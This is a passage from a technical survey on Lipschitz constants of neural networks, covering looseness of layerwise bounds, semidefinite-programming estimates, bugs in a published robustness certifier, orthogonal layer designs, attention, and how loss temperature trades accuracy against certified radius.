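*Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the looseness to three causes. One is weight matrices with very unequal singular values, as in the example above. Another is neurons that never activate. For example, the network ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) outputs zero for every x, so its true constant is 0, but its product bound is a million.

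The third cause of looseness is that the product bound ignores the biases. Consider the sum −ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 3) + ..., continued to 100 terms. Its slope is always 0 or 1, so its constant is 1, but the product bound is 100. If the biases instead alternate between 1 and −1, the constant rises to 50. Both networks have the same weights, so any valid bound computed only from the weights must be at least 50 for both.

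In random networks, the product bound can grow much faster with depth than the true constant. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied networks with random weights, no biases, and layers that are very wide compared with the depth. They proved that the true constant grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the depth, up to a fixed factor. From 1 to 10 hidden layers, that expression rises by a factor of 1.8, while the product bound rises by a factor of about 11,600 because each of the nine added matrices has a spectral norm of about 2.8.

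### What the product bound cannot certify

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) begins its case against the product bound with a result in favour of Lipschitz certificates. Suppose that any two inputs with different labels are more than c apart. Then a function much like von Luxburg and Bousquet's classifies every input correctly with Lipschitz constant 2/c. Its score at each input is +1 or −1, so it certifies a radius of 1/(2/c) = c/2.

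Real images of different classes are usually far enough apart for such a function to separate them by a wide margin. Huster and colleagues report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 in L2 distance from the nearest image of another class. A suitable function could therefore certify a radius of half that distance, 2.29, for these images, which is about 16 times the common test radius of 36/255. They concede that the function in their proof would probably do poorly on new images.

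Networks trained with a penalty on the product bound fell far short of this limit. In a two-layer MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, a stronger penalty increased the certified region up to a point, beyond which it only lowered clean accuracy. Certificates were similar on training and test images, and extra layers helped little. Huster and colleagues concluded that the networks were underfitting, meaning they could not represent the functions they needed.

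The product bound is loose even for the small ReLU network for |x| described earlier. Its first matrix is a column with entries 1 and −1, which produces x and −x. Its second is a row with entries 1 and 1, which adds the results after ReLU. Huster and colleagues measure distances in L∞, where a matrix's norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The column has norm 1 and the row has norm 2, so the product bound is 2. The true constant is 1, because exactly one of the two hidden neurons is active whenever x ≠ 0.

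No other ReLU network does better in L∞. Huster and colleagues prove this by bounding how much the slope of a network's output can vary along a straight line through the input space, in a direction of L∞ length 1. They define the slope's *intrinsic variability* as the sum of the sizes of all its changes along the line, plus the size of the slope at each far end. They show that this total is at most 2k in a network with product bound k.

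The proof bounds the total layer by layer. Each input coordinate has a constant slope of at most 1 along the line, so its total is at most 2, with at most 1 from each end. A linear layer multiplies the largest total by at most its norm. ReLU does not raise the total, because where it replaces a dip below zero with a flat stretch, the slope goes from negative to zero to positive, which is no more change than before. After all the layers, the total is at most 2 times the product of the norms.

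For |x|, the slope changes from −1 to 1, which contributes 2, and the two ends contribute 1 each. The total is 4, so k must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and nine bends has a total of 9 × 2 + 2 = 20, so k must be at least 10, although the true constant is 1. The certified radii are at most a tenth of what the true constant would allow. A sine wave that continues forever has no finite k.

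The proof covers only L∞. Huster and colleagues extend the limit to L2 on the false premise that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its L∞ norm. The column in their own example has an L∞ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of √2.

### Exact constants and why they are hard to compute

Considering both layers of the absolute value network together gives a tight bound. Each hidden neuron is either on or off, and the network is linear for any fixed on/off pattern. Its slope is 1 with only the first neuron on, −1 with only the second on, and 0 with both on or both off. The largest absolute slope is 1, which is the network's true Lipschitz constant.

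Huster and colleagues analyse this "paired-layer" approach, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang introduced for networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST it gave better results than the product bound. In one of the trained networks, the slope also varied more along a line than it could in any network with the same product bound, so training had used the extra freedom that the paired-layer approach allows.

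Checking every on/off pattern of the neurons is infeasible for large layers, because a layer with 100 hidden neurons has about 10³⁰ patterns. Some patterns also never occur, and including them can make the bound too large. The function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) has slope 1 when x is above 1 or below −1, and slope 0 in between, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The paired-layer bound is 2 because it includes the case where both neurons are on, which never happens.

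An exact method must find the steepest activation pattern that any input can produce. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. Exact algorithms exist for ReLU networks, but their running time can grow faster than any polynomial in the network's size.

### Semidefinite programming

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduces LipSDP, a method that tightens the bound without checking activation patterns. It uses the fact that a ReLU neuron's output moves in the same direction as its input and never farther. If the input changes by p and the output by q, then q lies between 0 and p, so q(p − q) ≥ 0. LipSDP looks for a weighted sum of these inequalities that proves the smallest bound on the whole network's constant.

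For the absolute value network, the proof fits on one line. Suppose x changes by t. The inputs of the two hidden neurons change by t and −t. Let a and b be the changes in their outputs, so that the network's output changes by a + b. Then

t² − (a + b)² = 2a(t − a) + 2b(−t − b) + (t − a + b)².

The first two terms on the right are at least zero by the fact about ReLU, and the third is a square. So |a + b| is at most |t|, and the constant is at most 1, compared with the product bound of 2.

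The weights were both 2 here, but in a large network a computer has to find them. It does this by solving a *semidefinite program*, an optimisation problem in which the unknown numbers must keep a certain matrix free of negative eigenvalues. Standard software can find the global optimum, but the time needed rises steeply with the size of the problem. With one weight per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a network with 500 hidden neurons in one layer and 735 seconds for one with 3,000. With one weight per layer, the larger network took 473 seconds, but this version gives looser bounds.

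Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network with 50,000 hidden neurons in 500 layers, in about 12 minutes. They split it into blocks of five layers, bounded each block and multiplied the results, which brought back the looseness of the product bound between blocks. The convolutional layer described earlier has 65,536 outputs, more than this whole network has hidden neurons. Later methods scale better, including another by Fazlyab and colleagues.

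On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than the two other methods tested. But according to Kuang and colleagues, the bounds for these networks still ranged from about 50 to 500. Certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 10 when L is 50 and about 100 when L is 500. LipSDP also does not use the biases, so its bound for the alternating sum above must be at least 50, although the true constant is 1.

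### How loose is the bound in trained networks?

Judging how loose an upper bound is also requires a lower bound. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) computed the network's slope at many real inputs and took the largest value as a lower bound. The true constant is at least this large because it bounds the slope at every input.

The first experiment used a small network trained to separate three classes of points in a plane. The steepest slope at any of the 45 training points was 135.8. Because the plane has only two dimensions, the whole region could also be sampled, and the steepest slope among a million points was 144.2. The product bound was 389.1, or 2.7 times the sampled maximum. The slope was steepest near the decision boundary, and the training points lay close enough to it to give a good estimate of the maximum.

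The gap is far larger in deep networks. For ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the upper and lower bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product bound was around 10²⁷ even before training. Residual connections contribute to this because each block adds its input to the output of a branch. If the branch has a constant of 1, the block's bound is 1 + 1 = 2, so 16 blocks multiply the bound by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

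Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer than the upper bound to the true constant on realistic inputs. They tested this on the smaller ResNet18 by taking the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes and averaging them in pairs. The slopes at these blends were larger than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence about inputs near the data, but the search could have missed a steeper region elsewhere, and a lower bound cannot certify that a network is robust.

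Their measurements also show that ordinary training makes networks steeper. In a small network with 256 hidden neurons, the lower bound grew by a factor of 63 during training and the upper bound by a factor of 66. The large upper bounds for ordinary networks are therefore partly due to steep slopes, not only to looseness in the bounds. The steepest slope measured for ResNet18 on the full ImageNet training set was about 280. Even if this were the exact constant, certifying a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 56.

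### Training until the bound is tight

Kuang and colleagues keep the simple product bound but train the network to make it smaller. They add the bound, multiplied by a small weight, to the training loss. The table compares the resulting networks with ordinary ones. Iris is a small data set of flower measurements.

| Network | Lower bound | Product bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, no penalty | 105.74 | 179.21 | 1.69 |
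| Iris, with penalty | 5.84 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, no penalty | 58.99 | 187.32 | 3.18 |
| MNIST, with penalty | 5.18 | 5.69 | 1.10 |

The lower bounds come from searching for pairs of inputs between which the output changes fastest. On MNIST, they show that the product bound is at most about 10% too high for the network trained with the penalty. The penalty also reduced the true constant by a factor of at least 10, from at least 59 to at most 5.7. The margin needed to certify a radius of 36/255 fell from 37 to 1.1.

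With the penalty, the error on MNIST test images fell from 1.70% to 1.41%. Under an attack with L2 changes of up to 0.5, it fell from 13.04% to 4.90%.

The penalty evens out the singular values of each matrix. It acts only on the largest one, so the smaller ones can grow without being penalized until they are nearly as large. Kuang and colleagues study a simplified case, a chain of square matrices whose product is the identity. They prove that the product bound is exactly 1, with no looseness, if and only if each matrix has equal singular values. Some networks build equal singular values into their layers from the start.

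They also replaced ReLU with a pair of functions, sine and cosine. One is steep where the other is flat, so the vector of their two slopes always has length 1 and no neuron goes dead. Trigonometric identities also let the biases be absorbed into the weights. In deeper networks, most of the improvement came from the penalty rather than the choice of function. ReLU had the loosest bounds and the worst fit, while the absolute value function often had the tightest bounds and the best fit.

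These results are compatible with the limit Huster and colleagues proved. A tight bound on the finished network does not show that training could have reached every function with that constant, because the penalty steers training away from functions for which the bound is loose. MNIST and Iris are easy enough to classify well with the remaining functions. Kuang and colleagues did not test harder images, such as CIFAR-10, or networks as deep as ResNet50.

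### When a certificate is wrong

Certificates are false if they use a value of L below the true constant. Power iteration underestimates each layer's norm whenever it stops early, and these errors compound across layers. If the estimate for each of 20 layers is 1% too low, the product is about 18% too low and every certified radius is about 22% too large.

Brau and colleagues point to *Gram iteration*, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. For the matrix with singular values 3 and 2, the Frobenius norm is √13, or 3.61. Multiplying the matrix's transpose by the matrix squares the singular values to 9 and 4. The Frobenius norm of the result is 9.85, and its square root gives a bound of 3.14. A second round, followed by a fourth root, gives 3.01. Each round tightens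 the bound because the largest singular value becomes more dominant. The bound is valid after any number of rounds, so stopping early gives a smaller certificate that still holds.

Errors in the code can do much more damage. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable flaws in the program that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published with their globally robust networks.

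The first was a bug that appeared when weights were small. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network, with no protection against attacks, to 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. This left the predictions and the true constant essentially unchanged, but it made the program compute constants that were far too small. The program reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and certified at an L2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images, so the true figure was at most 13.2%. Someone could use the flaw to publish a fragile network that appears robust.

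The second bug made the program certify a prediction at any radius when all class scores were equal, although a prediction with zero margin should not be certified. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

The third flaw came from floating-point arithmetic, which rounds extremely small numbers to zero. When the weights were very small, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0, which would make every certified radius infinite. Tobler and colleagues reported the first two flaws to the developers as bugs, but they regard the third as an inevitable result of using floating-point numbers for this calculation.

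They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks a proof that the code meets its specification. Their program stores numbers as exact fractions. It computes the layer bounds once, with a slower method that cannot underestimate them, and reuses them for every prediction. It checks that the predicted class leads each rival by more than the radius times a constant for that pair. This constant is the product of the norms of all layers but the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix. It is never larger than the general factor of √2 times the full product, and it is smaller when the two rows are similar.

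The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases and assumes that the network computes exactly, so it doesn't account for the network's own rounding errors. These are a particular concern for large networks that store numbers less precisely to save time and memory. Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt, the design with up to two billion parameters, uses reduced precision. With rounding, a layer that preserves lengths in exact arithmetic may stretch some vectors slightly.

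## How are networks built so that no layer amplifies a change?

If every layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the layerwise product bound is also at most 1, however many layers there are. The network is then 1-Lipschitz by design, and nobody has to estimate L after training. For a linear layer, the limit means that the weight matrix W has a spectral norm of at most 1. Most designs go further and aim for an orthogonal layer, with all singular values equal to 1. Brau and colleagues group the designs by whether they impose the limit in the loss, in the formula for the weights, or in the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights during training).

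### A penalty in the loss

Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖².

Here Wᵀ is the transpose of W, I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the bars stand for the Frobenius norm. The entries of WᵀW are the inner products of W's columns, so the penalty is zero exactly when the columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, which makes all the singular values 1.

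With a suitable step size, one step of gradient descent on the penalty alone replaces W with

W · (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

This is also one step of *Björck iteration*, a method from 1971 for finding the orthogonal matrix nearest to a given one. Each step replaces every singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

During training, however, the penalty competes with the classification loss, so the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal. If each of 20 layers has a spectral norm of 1.02, the product bound is 1.49, and a valid certificate must use that number instead of 1.

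ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, penalise a bound on the whole network instead. They add η · L² to the loss, where η is a weight and L comes from a semidefinite program like LipSDP. The cost of this program grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Their faster version starts by splitting the condition into one per layer, but the best solution for each layer is its squared spectral norm, which leads back to the product bound.

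### A map from free parameters to weights

A stricter approach computes the weight matrix W from a matrix θ of free parameters, using a map that gives an admissible W for every θ. Gradient descent can then change θ without restriction. After training, W can usually be computed once and stored, so the map adds no computation when the network is used.

| Map | Weight matrix W | Singular values of W |
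|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | θ / ‖θ‖, with the spectral norm | Largest is 1 |
| Björck iteration | Repeated steps from a rescaled θ | All approach 1 |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ | All 1 |
| Exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, with A = θ − θᵀ | All 1 |
| Almost-orthogonal layer | θ with each column rescaled | At most 1 |
| Block reflector | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | All 1 |

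The Cayley transform and the exponential both start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that transposing it only changes its sign. Suppose θ has the rows (2, 1) and (1.5, −1). Then A has the rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0). The Cayley transform multiplies two matrices:

- I − A, with the rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1)
- the inverse of I + A, with the rows (0.8, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8)

The product W has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The rows are perpendicular and each has length 1, so W is orthogonal. It turns the vector (3, 4) into (5, 0), and both vectors have length 5.

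The exponential of the same A is a rotation by 0.5 radians, with rows (0.878, −0.479) and (0.479, 0.878). Software has to cut the series short. Stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix with rows (0.875, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.875), which lengthens every vector by 0.8%.

Almost-orthogonal layers, which Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022, need neither an inverse nor repeated steps. For each column of θ, they add up the absolute values of its inner products with all columns, including itself, and divide the column by the square root of the sum. For the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the sums are 2 and 3, so the divisors are √2 and √3, and the resulting matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.41. If the columns of θ are already perpendicular, the result is exactly orthogonal.

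In a block reflector, θ has fewer columns than rows. The layer flips the sign of the part of its input in the span of these columns and leaves the rest unchanged. With the single column (1, 2), W is a mirror reflection with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6).

### What changes for convolutions

A convolution applies the same small kernel at overlapping positions, so limiting the kernel's norm does not limit the whole layer. One solution is to take the kernel's Fourier transform, which gives one small matrix per frequency, and make each matrix orthogonal with the Cayley transform or another map. A layer with 64 channels and images of 32 by 32 values then needs 1,024 orthogonalizations at every training step. The resulting kernel is as large as the image, so the network multiplies in frequency space, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every such layer, even after training.

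Other methods keep a small kernel. BCOP builds a 3-by-3 kernel from five orthogonalized matrices. SOC applies a skew-symmetric kernel repeatedly and sums the results as in the exponential series, using 5 terms during training and 12 afterwards. Almost-orthogonal layers rescale the kernel's channels, and the result can be stored as an ordinary convolution.

These choices greatly affect how much time and memory a network needs. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues tested seven designs in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. BCOP and the two Fourier-based designs took much longer for each training pass through the data, and the largest network of one Fourier-based design did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. Once trained, BCOP and almost-orthogonal layers were as fast as ordinary convolutions.

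### An optimizer that moves only among orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, has no map inside the network. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each update rotates them. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. An ordinary step would subtract a multiple of G, and the result would generally not be orthogonal. The optimizer first removes the part of G that would stretch W:

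g = G − ½ W(WᵀG + GᵀW).

The matrix Wᵀg is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal. With step size α, the update is

new W = W · exp(−α Wᵀg).

A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so in exact arithmetic W never breaks the limit.

Computing a full exponential at every step would be too slow, but large networks train with small steps, for which a few terms of the exponential's series are enough. If the Frobenius norm of the matrix in the exponential is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops the series after the squared term, which lengthens a vector by at most about one part in five million. It uses more terms for larger steps. The errors build up over many updates, so once per pass through the data, LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. The method adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

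A common way to stabilise training is to average the current weights with those from some steps earlier. This would break orthogonality, since the average of I and −I, for example, is zero. LipNeXt instead returns to the earlier weights, adds up the rotations made since then and applies half of the total.

According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has found an equivalent update for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no learned convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that leaving them out loses little in the case of convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around the image edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly change its sign. In one dimension, this is because a kernel that preserves distances must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. A kernel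 with several nonzero entries can be shifted until only the first and last of them overlap, and the product of those two is not zero.

Each LipNeXt block therefore computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

S shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and leaves the others in place. R and M are learned orthogonal matrices that mix the channels, and σ replaces a fixed share of the channels with their absolute values. The learned numbers p mark each position in the image. Hu and colleagues added p after finding that shifts padded with zeros worked better than shifts that wrap around. They suspected that the zeros helped by marking the edges of the image. Wrapping with p worked better than either zero padding or wrapping alone.

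### Why limiting the largest singular value is not enough

Spectral normalization divides a matrix by its largest singular value, which leaves the smaller ones below 1. In the earlier example, one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the other does the opposite. After normalization, each layer preserves one coordinate and multiplies the other by 0.25, so together they multiply both by 0.25. The product bound is still 1, so the certified radius is only a quarter of what the true constant would allow. Ten such pairs in a row shrink any change to about a millionth of its original size.

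To compute how each weight affects the loss, training passes gradients backwards through the transposes of the same matrices. The transposes have the same singular values, so the gradients shrink too, and the early layers barely learn.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, show that a network whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can have slope 1 only if every layer preserves the length of the gradient. They also prove that if such a network has slope 1 almost everywhere, every weight matrix can be replaced with one whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function.

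### ReLU and sorting

Even when the weight matrices are orthogonal, ReLU can shrink the gradient, because it blocks the gradient through every neuron with a negative input. The gradient keeps its full length only if all the neurons that affect the output are active, in which case ReLU changes nothing and the network is linear. More generally, Anil and colleagues prove that a network is linear if its weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1, its slope is 1 almost everywhere, and its activation function acts on each number separately, never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This is why norm-limited ReLU layers cannot produce |x| with its full slope.

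GroupSort avoids this because sorting only changes the order of the numbers, which preserves the length of both the signal and the gradient. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin or MinMax, and it is equivalent to taking an absolute value between two rotations. Rotating a pair (a, b) by 45 degrees gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the second number and rotating back gives the larger and the smaller of a and b. This is why LipNeXt can use absolute values instead of sorting.

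Anil and colleagues measured how much slope different networks use in practice. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks to score real images of digits high and computer-generated ones low. The table shows the gap between the two average scores, which is larger when a network makes better use of the slope it is allowed.

| Activation | Spectral normalization | Björck iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
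| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 |

Either change alone raised the gap by more than 40%, and both together more than doubled it. In another test, digit classifiers could have a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. With ReLU, the steepest slope on the training images was only about 8, even with orthogonal weights, while GroupSort came closer to the limit. Up to about 10% of the ReLU neurons were active for every image, so they acted as linear units.

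The evidence on shrinking gradients is mixed. Prach and colleagues looked for signs that designs with singular values below 1 train worse than orthogonal ones, and found none. All their networks used MaxMin, so ReLU was not a factor. A possible explanation from Hu and colleagues is that such layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. A map that only caps the singular values may therefore be enough if training raises the smaller ones on its own.

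### Residual layers with ReLU

The proof about ReLU does not cover residual connections. Ordinary residual blocks have a bound above 1, but the *convex potential layer*, which Laurent Meunier and colleagues proposed in 2022, subtracts the branch from the input instead of adding it:

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

For a fixed set of active neurons, the slope of the branch before scaling is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖². Multiplying this matrix by 2/‖W‖² puts its eigenvalues between 0 and 2. Subtracting the result from the identity gives the slope of the whole layer, which has eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so the layer never lengthens a change.

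With a single input, W = −1 and b = 0, the layer computes x + 2 · ReLU(−x), which equals |x| and has slopes of −1 and 1. With two inputs and W = (−1, 1)/√2, it returns the larger input and then the smaller, as MaxMin does.

Prach and colleagues found that designs with a built-in residual connection generally did better than those without. Among the designs without one, those that start training as the identity function did better than the rest.

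### What these networks can approximate

Anil and colleagues' proof of their theorem on GroupSort networks uses two properties of this family of networks. First, for any two inputs, some network in the family matches the target function at both. Second, if you take the larger of two networks' outputs at every input, or the smaller at every input, some network in the family computes the resulting function. Combining enough networks this way gives one that is close to the target everywhere in a closed and bounded region.

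The theorem covers functions that are 1-Lipschitz in L2 distance, but after the first layer it limits each matrix's L∞ norm instead of its spectral norm. The proof stacks the first matrices of two networks on top of each other, which leaves the size of each row unchanged but can raise the spectral norm from 1 to √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds with spectral norms.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove two results for ReLU networks built from subtracting residual layers like the one above. The first allows any width and depth and requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, with no separate limit on the matrix that feeds the input into the residual layers. Existing implementations limit that matrix to norm 1, so the theorem does not show that they can still approximate everything.

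Their second result explicitly constrains every part of the network and needs a width of only the number of inputs plus three, or 3,075 for CIFAR-10, though the depth can grow without limit. The construction adds linear maps between the residual layers. Some of these maps can lengthen a vector, but the network as a whole remains 1-Lipschitz.

Both results are for networks with a single output. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove that similar networks can come arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function, but those networks need not be 1-Lipschitz. Anil and colleagues also cover several outputs when all distances are measured in L∞.

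Another option is to approximate each output separately, as in *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), a paper on solving differential equations. Each output then has a constant of at most 1, so the lead of one score over another can shrink at most twice as fast as the input changes, and a radius of margin/2 is valid. This is 71% of the radius that a jointly 1-Lipschitz network would certify with the same margin. The general formula would give a smaller radius because it uses the constant for all outputs together, which can be as large as the square root of their number. With ten classes, that is about 3.2, which would cut the certified radius by more than two thirds. Classifiers do not need this formula, so the missing theorem matters less for classification than it seems.

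### Attention

Transformers process an image or text as a list of vectors called tokens. Attention applies a linear map to the tokens and replaces each one with a weighted average of the results. In the standard form, the weights are a softmax of the dot products between tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this form of attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the weights can change arbitrarily fast.

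Suppose the three tokens are the numbers 0, 10 and −10. The first token's dot products are all 0, so the weights are equal and its output is 0. Raising that token to 0.01 changes its dot products with the other two to 0.1 and −0.1. The weights shift towards 10, and the output rises to 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the input. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, the slope at 0 is about 6,667. The slope grows with the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

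If the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, a finite Lipschitz constant exists. But according to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), the known bounds on it grow with the number of tokens and the size of the inputs.

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. This gives a finite constant if the same matrix transforms both tokens before the comparison, but their L2 bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. LipsFormer, a 2023 design by Qi and colleagues, scales the vectors to length 1 before taking dot products, so that large tokens cannot produce large scores. It also gives the residual branches smaller weights and replaces layer normalization, whose slope grows without limit as the numbers within a token become equal.

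Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use the same idea as the convex potential layer. Their attention layer subtracts a weighted average of transformed tokens from the token x:

x − η · Σⱼ pⱼ A yⱼ.

The yⱼ are the tokens, A is a learned matrix, and the weights pⱼ come from softmax. The slope of the sum with respect to x is the covariance matrix of the vectors A yⱼ, a version of the variance that makes standard attention steep. If η is at most 2 divided by the largest possible squared length of any A yⱼ, the eigenvalues again stay between −1 and 1.

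This limit of 1 applies only to changes in x while the other tokens stay fixed. Furuya and colleagues prove that the constant for changes in the other tokens is finite, but not that it is at most 1. Someone attacking an image can change all its tokens at once, so a certificate would have to include that constant too. Furuya and colleagues also prove that their transformers can approximate any function that meets matching limits, again for a single output.

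Certified designs have mostly avoided the problem by removing attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a certified vision transformer that replaces attention with a shift that has no learned parameters, much as LipNeXt does. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and considered Lipschitz limits in transformers more useful for keeping training stable than for certification.

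## How does training choose between accuracy and certified radius?

If a network's Lipschitz constant is fixed, an input's certified radius depends only on its margin, and the inputs cannot all have large margins. Suppose a cat image and a dog image are 1 apart, and the network separates them with a single score whose slope is at most 1. The two scores can be 0.5 and −0.5, or 0.9 and −0.1, but not 0.9 and −0.9, because they can differ by at most 1. Training chooses among the possible divisions by minimising a loss function, so the choice of loss determines which inputs get more margin. Brau and colleagues describe losses for such networks as policies for allocating a fixed margin budget.

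### Why ordinary cross-entropy fits badly

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy. For a single score f(x) and a label y of +1 or −1, it is

loss = log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))).

The *temperature* τ multiplies the score before the loss turns it into a probability. Most software uses τ = 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it falls as the score moves further toward that class but never reaches zero.

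Huster and colleagues reported a minimum L2 separation of 4.58 between classes for 95% of CIFAR-10 images. If a classifier with Lipschitz constant 1 gives equal and opposite scores to two images from different classes at that distance, neither score can exceed 2.29 in size. At temperature 1, the probability of the correct class is then at most about 0.91 and the loss is at least about 0.10, even when both predictions are right and both certified radii are as large as they can be while staying equal. Multiplying those maximum scores by a temperature of 10 reduces the loss to about one ten-billionth.

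The temperature also changes which inputs influence training. An input's influence is the slope of its loss, τ/(1 + exp(τ · y · f(x))). At temperature 1, an input with a correct score of 2 has a quarter of the influence of one with a correct score of 0.1, so many secure inputs can outweigh a few insecure ones. At temperature 10, this ratio falls below one hundred-millionth, so training concentrates on misclassified inputs and those close to the boundary.

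Béthune and colleagues illustrate this with two classes that each consist of a large cluster with 90% of the inputs and a small one with 10%. The network treated the small clusters as noise when trained at low temperatures but fitted them when trained at high temperatures. Béthune and colleagues blame the default temperature of 1 for part of the poor accuracy that earlier papers reported for 1-Lipschitz networks.

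They also prove that when nothing limits the Lipschitz constant, it must go to infinity in any sequence of networks whose average cross-entropy on the training set approaches zero, provided that at least two different inputs have different labels. This is because an input's loss approaches zero only if its score grows without limit, while the distance between the two inputs stays the same. The norm of at least one weight matrix must also go to infinity, and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 for every training input.

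Without a limit on the Lipschitz constant, training tends to increase it but stops long before it becomes infinite. In an MNIST experiment by Béthune and colleagues, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. Limiting the constant removes the problem, because on a closed and bounded region some 1-Lipschitz function attains the lowest cross-entropy possible for such functions, at any temperature.

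### The most accurate and the most robust classifier

Béthune and colleagues identify the best 1-Lipschitz classifier when accuracy comes first and when certified radius comes first. If accuracy comes first, it is the signed distance function of the most accurate possible decision boundary, since this function has the largest certificates for that boundary.

If robustness comes first, a classifier can be rated by its mean certificate, which counts as negative wherever the prediction is wrong. For a single 1-Lipschitz score, this is the average of y · f(x). Anil and colleagues maximised the same quantity in their test with real and generated digits. Its maximum depends on the *Wasserstein distance* between the classes, which is the smallest average distance that the inputs of one class would have to move to match the distribution of the other.

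The classifier with the highest mean certificate can be very inaccurate. For example, 20 inputs might lie one unit apart on a line in this order: two positives, then eight pairs of a negative followed by a positive, then two negatives. At every point between the first and last inputs, more positives than negatives lie to the left, so a downward slope there raises the mean certificate. The optimal score therefore falls with slope 1 from the first input to the last and changes sign only once.

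Its mean certificate is 1.4, compared with 0.6 for the signed distance function. But it classifies at most 12 of the 20 inputs correctly, while the signed distance function gets all 20 right. The same pattern with 200 inputs allows at most 102 correct answers. Béthune and colleagues prove that the error rate can come arbitrarily close to 50%, even if the classes do not overlap.

A few inputs at the ends of the line, with very large margins, make up for many mistakes in the middle. This would not happen with certified robust accuracy, because margin beyond the test radius does not raise the score.

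The temperature τ in the cross-entropy loss controls the trade-off between accuracy and certified radius. For very small τ, cross-entropy is approximately log 2 − τ · y · f(x)/2, so minimising it maximises the mean certificate. As τ grows, the minimiser approaches the highest possible accuracy on the training set, but the risk of overfitting increases.

### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

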